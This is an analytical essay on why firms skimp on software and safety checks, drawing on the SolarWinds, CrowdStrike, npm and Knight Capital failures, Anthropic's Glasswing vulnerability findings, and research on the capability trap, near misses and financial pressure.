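In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security weaknesses. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation* (2025). The SEC permanently dropped the rest on 20 November 2025. Its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025),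 gives no reason beyond the agency's "discretion", and no court decided whether the remaining allegations were true. The case was about what the company told investors, so a penalty might have made other software firms more careful, but it would not have repaid the agencies for their clean-up.

### CrowdStrike

The July 2024 outage involved no attacker. CrowdStrike sells the Falcon sensor, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. The company had about 29,000 customers, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine.

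On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules that crashed the Windows computers that loaded them. It withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the file had already reached 8.5 million machines. The crashes disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals.

The cause was a counting error. Rules of this type could refer to 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, but the sensor supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every earlier rule had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed to read a 21st item. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read an item that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

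CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how the error got through:

- The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st position.
- The program that checked new rules before release assumed that the sensor would supply 21 items.
- CrowdStrike had tested an earlier rule of this type in a realistic environment in March, but it did not run each new rule through the same software that customers had.
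- The sensor had no safeguard against reading past the end of the list.
- New rules had no staged release.

Some of these checks took very little work. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike wrote one that compares the two counts, and had it in use eight days later. That check looks more obvious in hindsight than it was, because a programmer who doesn't know about a mismatch has thousands of other things to compare.

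The lack of a staged release is harder to excuse, because staging limits the damage even when nobody knows what the bug is. CrowdStrike already staged new versions of the sensor itself. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that these went first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and that customers could stay one or two versions behind. If the new rules had gone to 1% of machines first, and the crashes had stopped the release there, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

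CrowdStrike treated rules differently because they exist to respond quickly to new kinds of attack, and any delay leaves customers exposed for longer. But the rules it sent out on 19 July were meant to gather data on possible new techniques, so delaying them by an hour or two would probably have done very little harm.

The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. The estimate leaves out losses to smaller firms, other countries and stranded passengers. CrowdStrike's standard contract limits what a customer can recover to roughly the fees it has paid. The company reported direct costs in the tens of millions of dollars in the months after the outage, and gave customers extra products to keep them. Even a bill of $200 million would have been less than 4% of the Parametrix estimate. Delta Air Lines, which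 put its losses at $500 million, sued for gross negligence, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the case go ahead.

CrowdStrike's shareholders briefly lost more than Parametrix estimated the outage had cost the company's customers. The share price fell by about a third in two weeks, evidently because investors feared that customers would leave or win large damages. Most customers stayed, and within a year the shares had more than recovered. The recovery suggests that a firm can survive such a failure quite comfortably, even if the first two weeks look ruinous.

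CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages and watches for problems before each wider release. It tests every new rule and lets customers decide when and where to accept updates. It also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

### Who could have checked?

| | Who could have prevented it | What the check would have cost | Who bore most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | OpenSSL's developers, or any company using the code | About $650,000 a year for six developers | Websites and their users |
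| SolarWinds | SolarWinds | Several separate builds of each release | Federal agencies and other hacked customers |
| CrowdStrike | CrowdStrike | A short delay for each set of rules | Customers, and their passengers and patients |

The evidence of underinvestment is strongest for CrowdStrike, which skipped a cheap check that it already used elsewhere. Greater liability might have changed that decision, because the company could afford to pay damages. Liability would not have helped OpenSSL, whose developers could not have paid damages and needed funding. SolarWinds is the least clear of the three cases, because the attackers were patient and skilled and would have adapted to at least some defences. They made a test run in October 2019, months before the real attack.

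A more recent attack exploited both volunteers and a large company's service. JavaScript programmers get much of their code from npm, a public library of packages run by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. In September 2025 a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud stole package authors' login details and used them to publish infected versions of those authors' other packages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. GitHub then announced stricter login rules for authors, but a second wave arrived in November, before the rules had fully taken effect.

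A firm that downloads hundreds of packages can't realistically inspect every new version. GitHub can check each version once for everyone, which takes much less work in total, but it bears little of the loss when a bad package gets through. Stricter rules also take up volunteer authors' time, and some may give up.

### Cheap discovery and slow repair

AI has since made finding security flaws much cheaper. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding such flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that progress in software security was now limited by how fast people could verify, report and fix flaws, rather than by how fast they could find them.

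By 2 November Anthropic had counted 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. It keeps a public ledger of some of them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a breakdown by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck:

| Status in the ledger | Number |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
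| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

The figure of 217 is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the ledger with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws that maintainers had patched, whether or not they had replied to the report. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, so maintainers had fixed about one in eight. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, which may help explain why it chose the harsher reading.

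The backlog is growing on either count. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 2,096 reported flaws without a recorded fix and 421 patched flaws on the dashboard. By November, there were about 2,800 more flaws without a recorded fix and only 208 more patched ones. Finders usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and many of the newer reports may still have been within that period, so some fixes could be on their way.

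Many reports also turn out to be wrong or unimportant. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 34 published reports from Anthropic. They rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had yet to check nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). If each took two hours, checking all 34 would take 68 hours, more than three times what OpenSSL's yearly donations could buy before Heartbleed. Anthropic says that 94.2% of its findings are genuine, but this figure covers only the roughly 6,400 that outside security firms had examined, about a sixth of the total. Severity is also uncertain. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

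Glasswing accounts for a small share of reported software flaws. By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 93,450 entries for 2026 in the public catalogue of software flaws and could trace 442 of them to Anthropic. Attackers had exploited only two of those 442. That could mean the flaws were never very dangerous, or that maintainers fixed the dangerous ones in time.

Suppose the maintainers of a volunteer project have 50 days a year for security. A real flaw takes a day to fix, and a false report takes a quarter of a day to reject. When they received 40 reports a year, half of them real, they needed 25 days and fixed all 20 flaws. Now that flaws are easier to find, they receive 400 reports, half of them real, and would need 250 days. In 50 days they can fix 40 flaws, twice as many as before, but another 160 remain.

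Those 160 may also be more dangerous than they used to be, because attackers can use AI to find them too. So a day of a maintainer's time is worth more to everyone who uses the software. But the maintainers earn no more for it than they did in 2014, and each user still has the same reason to let others pay.

Firms that own their code seem to be coping better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic's corporate customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with one of its publicly available models. Anthropic attributes the difference from open source largely to the fact that companies fix their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). These counts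 may include many small problems, so they aren't directly comparable with the 629. But the gap is what one would expect if money and staff now limit repair more than discovery does.

AI could also reduce the work of repair. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes a free scanner, launched by Anthropic in October 2026, that sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes. If a proposed fix cut the work on a real flaw from a day to a quarter of a day, the project in the example could deal with 100 of its 200 flaws instead of 40. Somebody would still have to review each fix, because a bad one, if accepted, would reach every user as a trusted update.

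The scanner also shifts some of the work of checking reports to maintainers. Anthropic used to have people examine most findings before it sent them out, but by October they had examined only about 6,000 of more than 29,000. It has now sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. Maintainers may prefer an unchecked warning to none, but they then have to separate real flaws from false ones themselves. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers process reports. It also plans to shorten the disclosure period for serious flaws from the usual 90 days to 30 in January 2027. Unlike a company, a volunteer project may have no engineers it can move from other work to meet that deadline.

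## Why did Knight Capital skip checks that protected its own money?

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault caused it to buy and sell billions of dollars of shares by mistake over about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million of its own money, so it can't have failed to guard against the fault mainly because others would bear the loss.

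Knight may even have lost more than society as a whole did. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reports that in 75 stocks, Knight made more than 20% of all trades by volume and helped to move the price by more than 5%. In 37 of those, it made more than half of the trades by volume and the price moved by more than 10%. These price moves gave some other traders worse prices and others better ones. Much of Knight's loss went to the people it traded with, so ϑ, the share of the total loss that the firm bears, was probably above 1.

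### How the failure happened

Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the agency's findings, which are the most detailed public account of the failure. The fault was in a router called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

The router contained an old function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the router once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, which disconnected it from Power Peg. Nobody retested Power Peg after the change.

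In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once turned Power Peg on. On 27 July it began installing the code on the router's eight servers, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. No second technician reviewed the work, and no written procedure required a review. Installing the code in stages didn't expose the mistake, presumably because no live orders used the flag until the programme opened.

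At 8:01 on 1 August an internal system began e-mailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already traded. While filling 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

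These positions built up in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded the limit. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limit or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Power Peg then started running on those as well.

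### What the missing checks would have cost

Two years earlier, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) estimated the cost of some of these controls. It put the average at about $40,000 for upgrading a broker's existing risk controls and about $270,000 for building a new system. Brokers who commented on the proposal thought the cost would be higher, from $500,000 to more than $2 million a year.

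The SEC's figures work out to about $233 per hour of staff time. The table applies that rate to the checks the SEC didn't price. The hours are rough guesses, and the last column is a judgment made with hindsight.

| Missing check | Estimated cost | Would it have stopped the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting Power Peg in 2005 | $9,000 (one week) | Probably, if Knight had then repaired or deleted it |
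| A second technician reviewing each installation | $500 each time (two hours) | Probably |
| Sending the error e-mails to people who monitored the router | $6,000 (three days), plus time spent on false alarms | Possibly, as staff would have had 89 minutes to find the fault |
| Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it | $40,000 to $270,000 | Almost all of it, if a mismatch stopped the router |
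| An automatic stop when positions pass a limit | $40,000 to $270,000, or over $2 million a year on the brokers' highest figure | Almost all of it |
| Written instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system | $19,000 (two weeks) | Only part, but each minute saved was worth about $10 million |

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute, and the firm eventually lost about 7% of their value. At that pace, an automatic stop set at $100 million would have triggered after about 40 seconds and limited the loss to roughly $7 million. A stop at the account's actual $2 million limit would have triggered in about a second, but it might have interrupted normal trading.

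Knight couldn't know which installation would go wrong, so it is fairer to compare the $460 million with the cost of reviewing every installation. If Knight made 200 a year, reviewing them all would cost about $93,000 a year, which would be worthwhile if it prevented one such loss every 5,000 years. Even an automatic stop that cost $2 million a year would pay for itself by preventing one every 230 years.

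These figures leave out the cost of slower trading. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), based on interviews with more than 30 people in the industry, reports that most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies. They did so because a check delays the order and the firm may miss the price it wanted. This could explain a reluctance to add checks inside the router, but not the lack of a second technician, who wouldn't have delayed any orders.

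### A rule that already applied

Federal regulations already required Knight to have some of these controls. The Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, and orders that would take the firm past a preset capital limit, before they reach an exchange. It took effect for brokers in July 2011, except for some parts that the SEC postponed until the end of November, so the whole rule had applied for eight months when the router failed.

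When the SEC adopted the rule, it gave an example much like Knight's failure. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second for two minutes before anyone notices, placing $720 million of orders. The agency thought brokers clearly had a financial interest in protecting themselves against this.

Knight reviewed its controls before the July deadline and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned, either in that review or in later ones.

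The rule also requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that its controls comply. The certificate that Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, signed in March 2012 was defective because it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that Joyce believed the controls complied. Better wording would not have prevented the loss, because Knight had overlooked the router in the reviews behind the certificate.

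In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay $12 Million*, a law firm's note to clients, points out that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule. WilmerHale thought some of the charges, including the lack of a second technician, were closer to Regulation SCI, a broader rule on trading systems that the SEC had proposed but not yet adopted.

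The $12 million penalty was less than 3% of the $460 million trading loss, so it would hardly have persuaded Knight to add a control if the prospect of the loss had not. The rule was more likely to help by making Knight look for risks it had missed, which a list of existing controls could not do.

### What the owners lost

Limited liability is a weak explanation for the missing checks, because Knight could pay for this loss in full. In its third-quarter results, Knight Capital (2012) reported that its shareholders' equity had been $1.4 billion a year earlier, about three times the loss.

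Knight still nearly collapsed, because customers and trading partners lost confidence in it and it ran short of cash. On 6 August it raised $400 million from investors including Blackstone, TD Ameritrade and Getco, a rival trading firm. In return, the investors received stock convertible into 73% of the company, according to the Associated Press's *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012). Knight merged with Getco the following July.

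The existing shareholders probably lost more than the $460 million. Knight Capital's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, shows that the shares closed at $11.55 or higher throughout the second quarter and at $3.53 or lower throughout the fourth, a fall of at least 69%. Outside investors' shares had been worth $839 million at the end of June, so the fall cost them at least $580 million. An index of similar firms rose by about 25% over the year.

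Limited liability might have made Knight less concerned about an even larger disaster. At that morning's average pace, its losses would have passed $1.4 billion after about two and a quarter hours. But the checks in the table were worth buying just to prevent the loss it actually suffered. Knight could also easily afford them, since it had spent $879 million over the years buying back its own shares.

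The employees who would have done the checking had less at stake than the shareholders. In WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?*, a software supplier argues that a bank's own programmers gain little from testing and risk almost nothing by skipping it, because they can find another job. The supplier competes with in-house programmers, so has a reason to criticise them. The argument is plausible, but the SEC's findings don't show that anyone at Knight reasoned this way.

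### An ordinary error?

Another possibility is that Knight made the kind of mistake that well-run firms also make. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on a software engineering blog, criticises treating the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. Listing what employees failed to do doesn't explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. Engineers also depart from procedures when nothing goes wrong, so finding a departure before an accident proves little. The post asks whether readers would think Knight equally careless if the same mistakes had cost it $1,000.

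The Chicago Fed's interviews give this view some support. Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money, and all of the exchanges had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. The researchers found no clear pattern in the causes. One firm had a second incident because someone introduced a new bug while fixing the first. Drawing on 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm, Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, similarly argue that automated markets are prone to large accidents because their parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another quickly. But they think firms can reduce some of the risk by learning from organisations that run dangerous operations safely.

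Ordinary error is a good explanation for the missed server, since a technician will sometimes miss one and a second technician will sometimes miss it too. It's a much weaker explanation for the size of the loss, because an automatic stop works even if nobody has predicted the fault. Knight could have lost much less even if it couldn't have prevented the mistake.

### A misjudged risk

Knight most likely skipped the checks because it underestimated how much a faulty router could cost. It used several of the missing controls elsewhere. Other groups at the firm had written procedures for installing code, and one trading group had some strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. The systems that handled orders before they reached the router, SMARS, also checked for errors. Knight apparently assumed that if the orders entering the router were correct, the orders leaving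 it would be too.

Knight's own experience may have misled it about the size of the danger. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices in the real market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist. It didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, even though the Market Access Rule was already in force.

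If a manager assumed that such a fault could cost at most $7.5 million, a $270,000 control would have to reduce the chance of a loss by 3.6 percentage points to be worth buying, and the manager might reasonably turn it down. With $460 million at stake, a reduction of 0.06 points would be enough. So a manager who was right about how often systems fail could still reject a control that was well worth its price, by underestimating the possible loss.

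This explanation relies on what Knight did, because the SEC's findings don't include any risk estimate its managers made beforehand. As Kitchen Soap points out, the SEC's job was to decide whether Knight had broken SEC rules. In US aviation, a separate agency investigates why accidents happen, but electronic trading had no equivalent.

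## Why is the value of checking hard to see from inside a firm?

Like most managers, Knight's managers had little experience of large failures to learn from. In the running example, a $3 million check lowers the yearly chance of a $400 million failure from 2% to 1%. Over four years, the chance of seeing no failure is 96% for a manager who buys the check and 92% for one who skips it.

A clean record is almost no evidence that a check works. Suppose a manager thinks a check is equally likely to halve the risk of failure or to do nothing. After four years with the check and no failures, the manager should raise the probability that it works from 50% to 51%.

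The check's cost appears in every budget, but its benefit is a loss that nobody observes because the check prevented it. Over four years the check costs $12 million and has about a 4% chance of preventing a failure. A manager who cuts it can report a $12 million saving, and there is about a 96% chance that the cut will make no difference before they leave. Successful prevention can look like waste, as it did to some people when few computers failed at the start of the year 2000, and voters seldom reward governments for preventing disasters.

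Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how much a clean record proves. If a system gets through n independent trials without failing, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. This is because a system with failure rate p gets through n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The firm in the example would need about 150 years without a failure to rule out a yearly failure rate of 2%. Running 100 copies of the system for 18 months would not be a substitute, because they would all contain the same bugs.

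### The capability trap

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains how pressure for output can gradually reduce prevention work, even in a firm of capable, well-meaning people. It draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals, oil and semiconductors. The title came from an engineer at a car company.

In their model, a team's output depends on how many hours it works and on its capability, which is how much good work it gets done per hour. Time spent on maintenance, training and better methods builds up capability, and without that time it slowly wears away. A software team's capability would include an up-to-date set of tests and people who understand them. When output falls below the target, four feedback loops can start:

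- Work Harder: managers demand more, people put in longer hours, and output rises at once.
- Work Smarter: managers invest in better methods, and output rises after a delay of months or years.
- Shortcuts: people with no more hours to give take time from maintenance and improvement. Output rises, because capability hasn't worn away yet.
- Reinvestment: as capability wears away, output falls and the pressure grows, so people take even more time from prevention. This loop can also run the other way, with better methods freeing time for further improvement.

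Shortcuts improve results at first and worsen them later, while investment in prevention does the reverse. Repenning and Sterman call the downward spiral that comes from relying on shortcuts the capability trap.

Managers in the trap tend to overestimate how well pressure works. Suppose they press for more output and get the equivalent of six extra hours of work per person each week, two from shorter breaks and four from skipped training and maintenance. Managers who can't see the skipped work will think their pressure was three times as effective as it was, and that their staff had been slacking. When output falls months later, they are likely to apply more pressure.

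Staff make the value of checking harder to see by hiding problems. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone concealed known defects and hoped that someone else's would be discovered first. Firms also tend to promote people who rescue failing projects, while engineers who prevent a crisis have no comparable achievement to show. Those promoted then favour others like themselves.

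The best evidence comes from the chemical company Du Pont. In 1991 it found that it spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders. Yet its plants ran 10 to 15% less of the time, because mechanics were too busy fixing breakdowns to prevent them. A team at the company turned a model of the problem into a game that let staff experience years of running a plant in a few hours. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that didn't. Du Pont didn't assign plants to the programme at random, so better management may explain some of the difference.

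A BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the same game in 1994. Its maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, as the model predicts. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. The team's members had known about the problem and how to fix it for eight years. BP was paying for the wasted butane itself, so a low ϑ can't explain the delay.

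These cases concern maintenance, where the benefits of prevention appear fairly soon. A refinery with hundreds of pump failures a year can tell within a year or two whether failures are falling. A firm that guards against a failure expected once in 50 years gets no such feedback, so the trap should be harder to escape. A later paper, *The Capability Trap*, notes that empirical work has centred on manufacturing and petrochemicals. It suggests that the trap also exists in mass transit, foster care and health care, but offers only an initial assessment.

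### Why cutting corners often works

Most large accounting studies find that firms that manage their earnings to meet targets tend to do well, though one would expect more of them to collapse if such shortcuts were so harmful. *Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014) offers a model that could explain both the success of most of these firms and the occasional disaster.

In the model, a firm has h hours of effort. It spends a share u of them on earning revenue now and the rest on building capability, C. Capability changes at the rate

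dC/dt = ρ(1 − u)h − C/τ

where ρ is how productive the investment is and τ is how long capability lasts on average. Revenue, before any random shocks, is C^(1−β) × (uh)^β, so β measures how much revenue depends on current effort. A firm that wants the highest steady revenue should set u equal to β, which eventually brings capability to its best level, C*.

The managers in the model adjust that split when things go wrong. Without shocks, their rule comes to

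u = β(C*/C)^(γ−1), up to a maximum of 1

where γ (gamma) measures how hard they try to keep revenue steady. If γ is below 1, managers who have lost capability put more effort into rebuilding it. If γ is above 1, they put more effort into revenue, to make up for what the lost capability would have earned.

This table uses β = 0.5, as in the paper's simulations, and γ = 1.5, a fairly strong focus on revenue.

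| Capability, compared with the best level | Effort spent on revenue | Effort left for capability | Effort needed to keep capability from falling | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Stays the same |
| 50% | 71% | 29% | 25% | Recovers |
| 30% | 91% | 9% | 15% | Keeps falling |

The tipping point is at about 38% of the best level. A firm above it can cut investment in a bad year and recover, but the same policy leads to collapse if the firm is below it. Managers who try harder to protect revenue have less room to cut, because the tipping point rises from 3% of the best level when γ is 1.2 to 78% when γ is 1.8.

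A manager cannot easily find out where the tipping point is. In one pair of simulations, a firm with γ = 1.5 recovers from a temporary shock that cuts revenue by 25%, but a 30% shock ruins it. A manager who has survived several mild downturns by cutting training and maintenance will have learned that such cuts work, and might cut more deeply next time.

Rahmandad and colleagues also simulated 1,000 firms for each combination of γ and the variability of demand. Firms with γ of 1 or less never failed. When demand was volatile and γ was above about 1.5, most firms failed. The most aggressive survivors were disproportionately firms that had been lucky enough to have long runs of good demand, which gave them high capability, smooth revenue and above-average returns. Managers at other firms might well take them as models.

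In this model, most firms that cut corners do well for years because they start with capability to spare. The model was not fitted to real firms, and its managers never change their rule, although real managers might notice the decline. Failure in the model is also a gradual loss of capability, whereas a software disaster can happen in 45 minutes. A firm can also skip a check for years without harm simply because failures are rare. At a 2% yearly risk, about half of all firms would go 34 years without one.

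### Near misses

Near misses, events that could have become disasters but by luck did not, could supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose the failure in the running example begins with a serious fault, which occurs in 20% of years, and one in ten of these faults causes the $400 million loss. The yearly chance of a disaster is still 2%, but a manager who stays four years has a 59% chance of seeing at least one serious fault.

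People tend to count near misses as successes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Only luck separated the near miss from the failure, yet the manager got similar ratings for a near miss and a success, and significantly different ones for a failure.

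In a second set of experiments, participants who had information about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier of two options. Dillon and Tinsley found that these participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. This suggests that they weren't just responding sensibly to evidence that the system was sturdier than they had thought. The decisions were hypothetical, though some participants came from NASA, which has to make real ones.

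Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Sandman, in *interpreting near misses*, contrasts these "resilient" near misses with "vulnerable" ones, which people see as disasters that almost happened. People take fewer precautions after a resilient near miss, but their precautions stay about the same after a vulnerable one. If that is right, even an alarming near miss may not persuade a firm to check more.

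### How deviations become normal

A run of near misses can change what a firm considers acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. After several flights, engineers found damage that the design did not allow for. The shuttle had returned safely each time, so engineers and managers studied the damage, accepted it, and came to expect it on the next flight.

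*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes Vaughan's remark that people may puzzle over contradictory evidence but "usually succeed in pushing it aside" until something too clear to misread changes their minds. Similarly, staff who get many harmless automatic warnings may stop reading them, which may be why nobody at Knight acted on the 97 error e-mails.

Others put more weight on concealment. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) describes a review of more than 500 industrial, environmental and technological disasters. The review found that people had seen signs of danger, but fear of blame, bad incentives and company culture had suppressed the warnings. Before the Challenger launch, engineers had data showing that O-ring damage rose sharply in the cold, but managers went ahead at 2 °C. Because the review covers only disasters, it can't show how often firms suppress similar warnings and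 no disaster follows.

Protecting people who report problems should help if employees hide a danger because they fear blame. It will help little if they have come to see the danger as normal, because they will have little to report. In that case, the firm would do better to write down the system's safety limits before it goes into use, and to have someone outside the team decide whether to relax them.

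### Financial pressure

Research on workplace injuries suggests how firms treat prevention when money is short. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rise with a firm's debt and when its cash flow unexpectedly falls, and drop when cash flow unexpectedly rises. They also found that a firm's value falls substantially as its injury rate rises, so cutting spending on safety may not even benefit shareholders.

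Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied American firms that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts. Managers of these firms are more likely to have strained to reach the target. According to *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), an article reposted by MEC&F Expert Engineers, the sample had 35,350 yearly observations of individual workplaces at 868 firms. Injury rates were 5 to 15% higher when a firm met or just beat the forecast. Firms that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably had lower rates, so poor performance alone doesn't explain the result.

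The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and with cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Caskey and Ozel add that the effect was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and in firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Both results suggest that a higher ϑ makes firms less willing to sacrifice safety to meet a profit target.

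Other studies also link debt to worse safety. Lenders gain power over a firm that breaks a condition of its loan. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) compares firms that narrowly broke a condition with firms that narrowly avoided doing so, and finds that safety gets worse when lenders take more control. *Debt-laden firms are more likely to risk work safety* (2020) reports that among more than 4,000 British manufacturers, a 20% increase in debt went with a roughly equal rise in breaches of safety rules.

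But a shortage of money only partly explains why firms underinvest in checking. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examines American metal mines, whose income depends on world prices. When prices rose, injuries and safety violations went up substantially, even though the mines were earning more. Extra cash reduced injuries when it didn't come with a higher price for new output. A higher price makes each hour of production more valuable, so an hour spent on safety instead gives up more revenue. Software firms face a similar choice when demand is high and a month of testing means a month of lost sales.

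Analysts may encourage managers to chase forecasts, but their questions can also help improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that firms followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors.

None of these studies measures the verification of automated systems. Injuries are common enough for governments to count them each year, and employers pay for some of them. If firms still cut back on preventing injuries, they have even less reason to maintain checks against a failure that may be decades away.

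### Can firms measure prevention?

Firms can find out whether their checks work without waiting for a disaster. They can track leading indicators, which are measurements that tend to change before a disaster, such as the number of overdue repairs. They can log incidents and near misses. They can also inject faults, deliberately putting errors into a system to see whether the checks catch them.

The use of near misses is most developed in nuclear power. As *The fair reward problem* (2019) explains, analysts there can rate how close a near miss was by the probability that it would have led to an accident. For example, a firm that logged two serious faults in ten years, each with a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster, could estimate its yearly risk of disaster at 2% even if it had never had one.

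This works in nuclear power partly because engineers have detailed models of how one fault leads to another, and because a regulator monitors the plants. In the United States, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, a problem is called a "near miss" when it raises the risk of damage to the reactor core so much that the regulator sends an inspection team. A plant's managers therefore can't just count the event as a success. Few software firms have either the models or the inspectors, and a firm that guesses the one-in-ten figure wrongly will misjudge the risk by the same factor.

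Logs also depend on people reporting honestly and on someone using the reports. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, a study of one Chinese hospital's nursing service, concluded that learning from near misses was much harder than expected. The study relied largely on staff recollections, and its findings may not apply elsewhere. A firm that rewards managers for low incident counts may get fewer reports rather than fewer incidents, as the "liars' club" suggests. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations using AI make near misses easy to report, protect the people who report them, and have a set routine for turning reports into new tests and rules.

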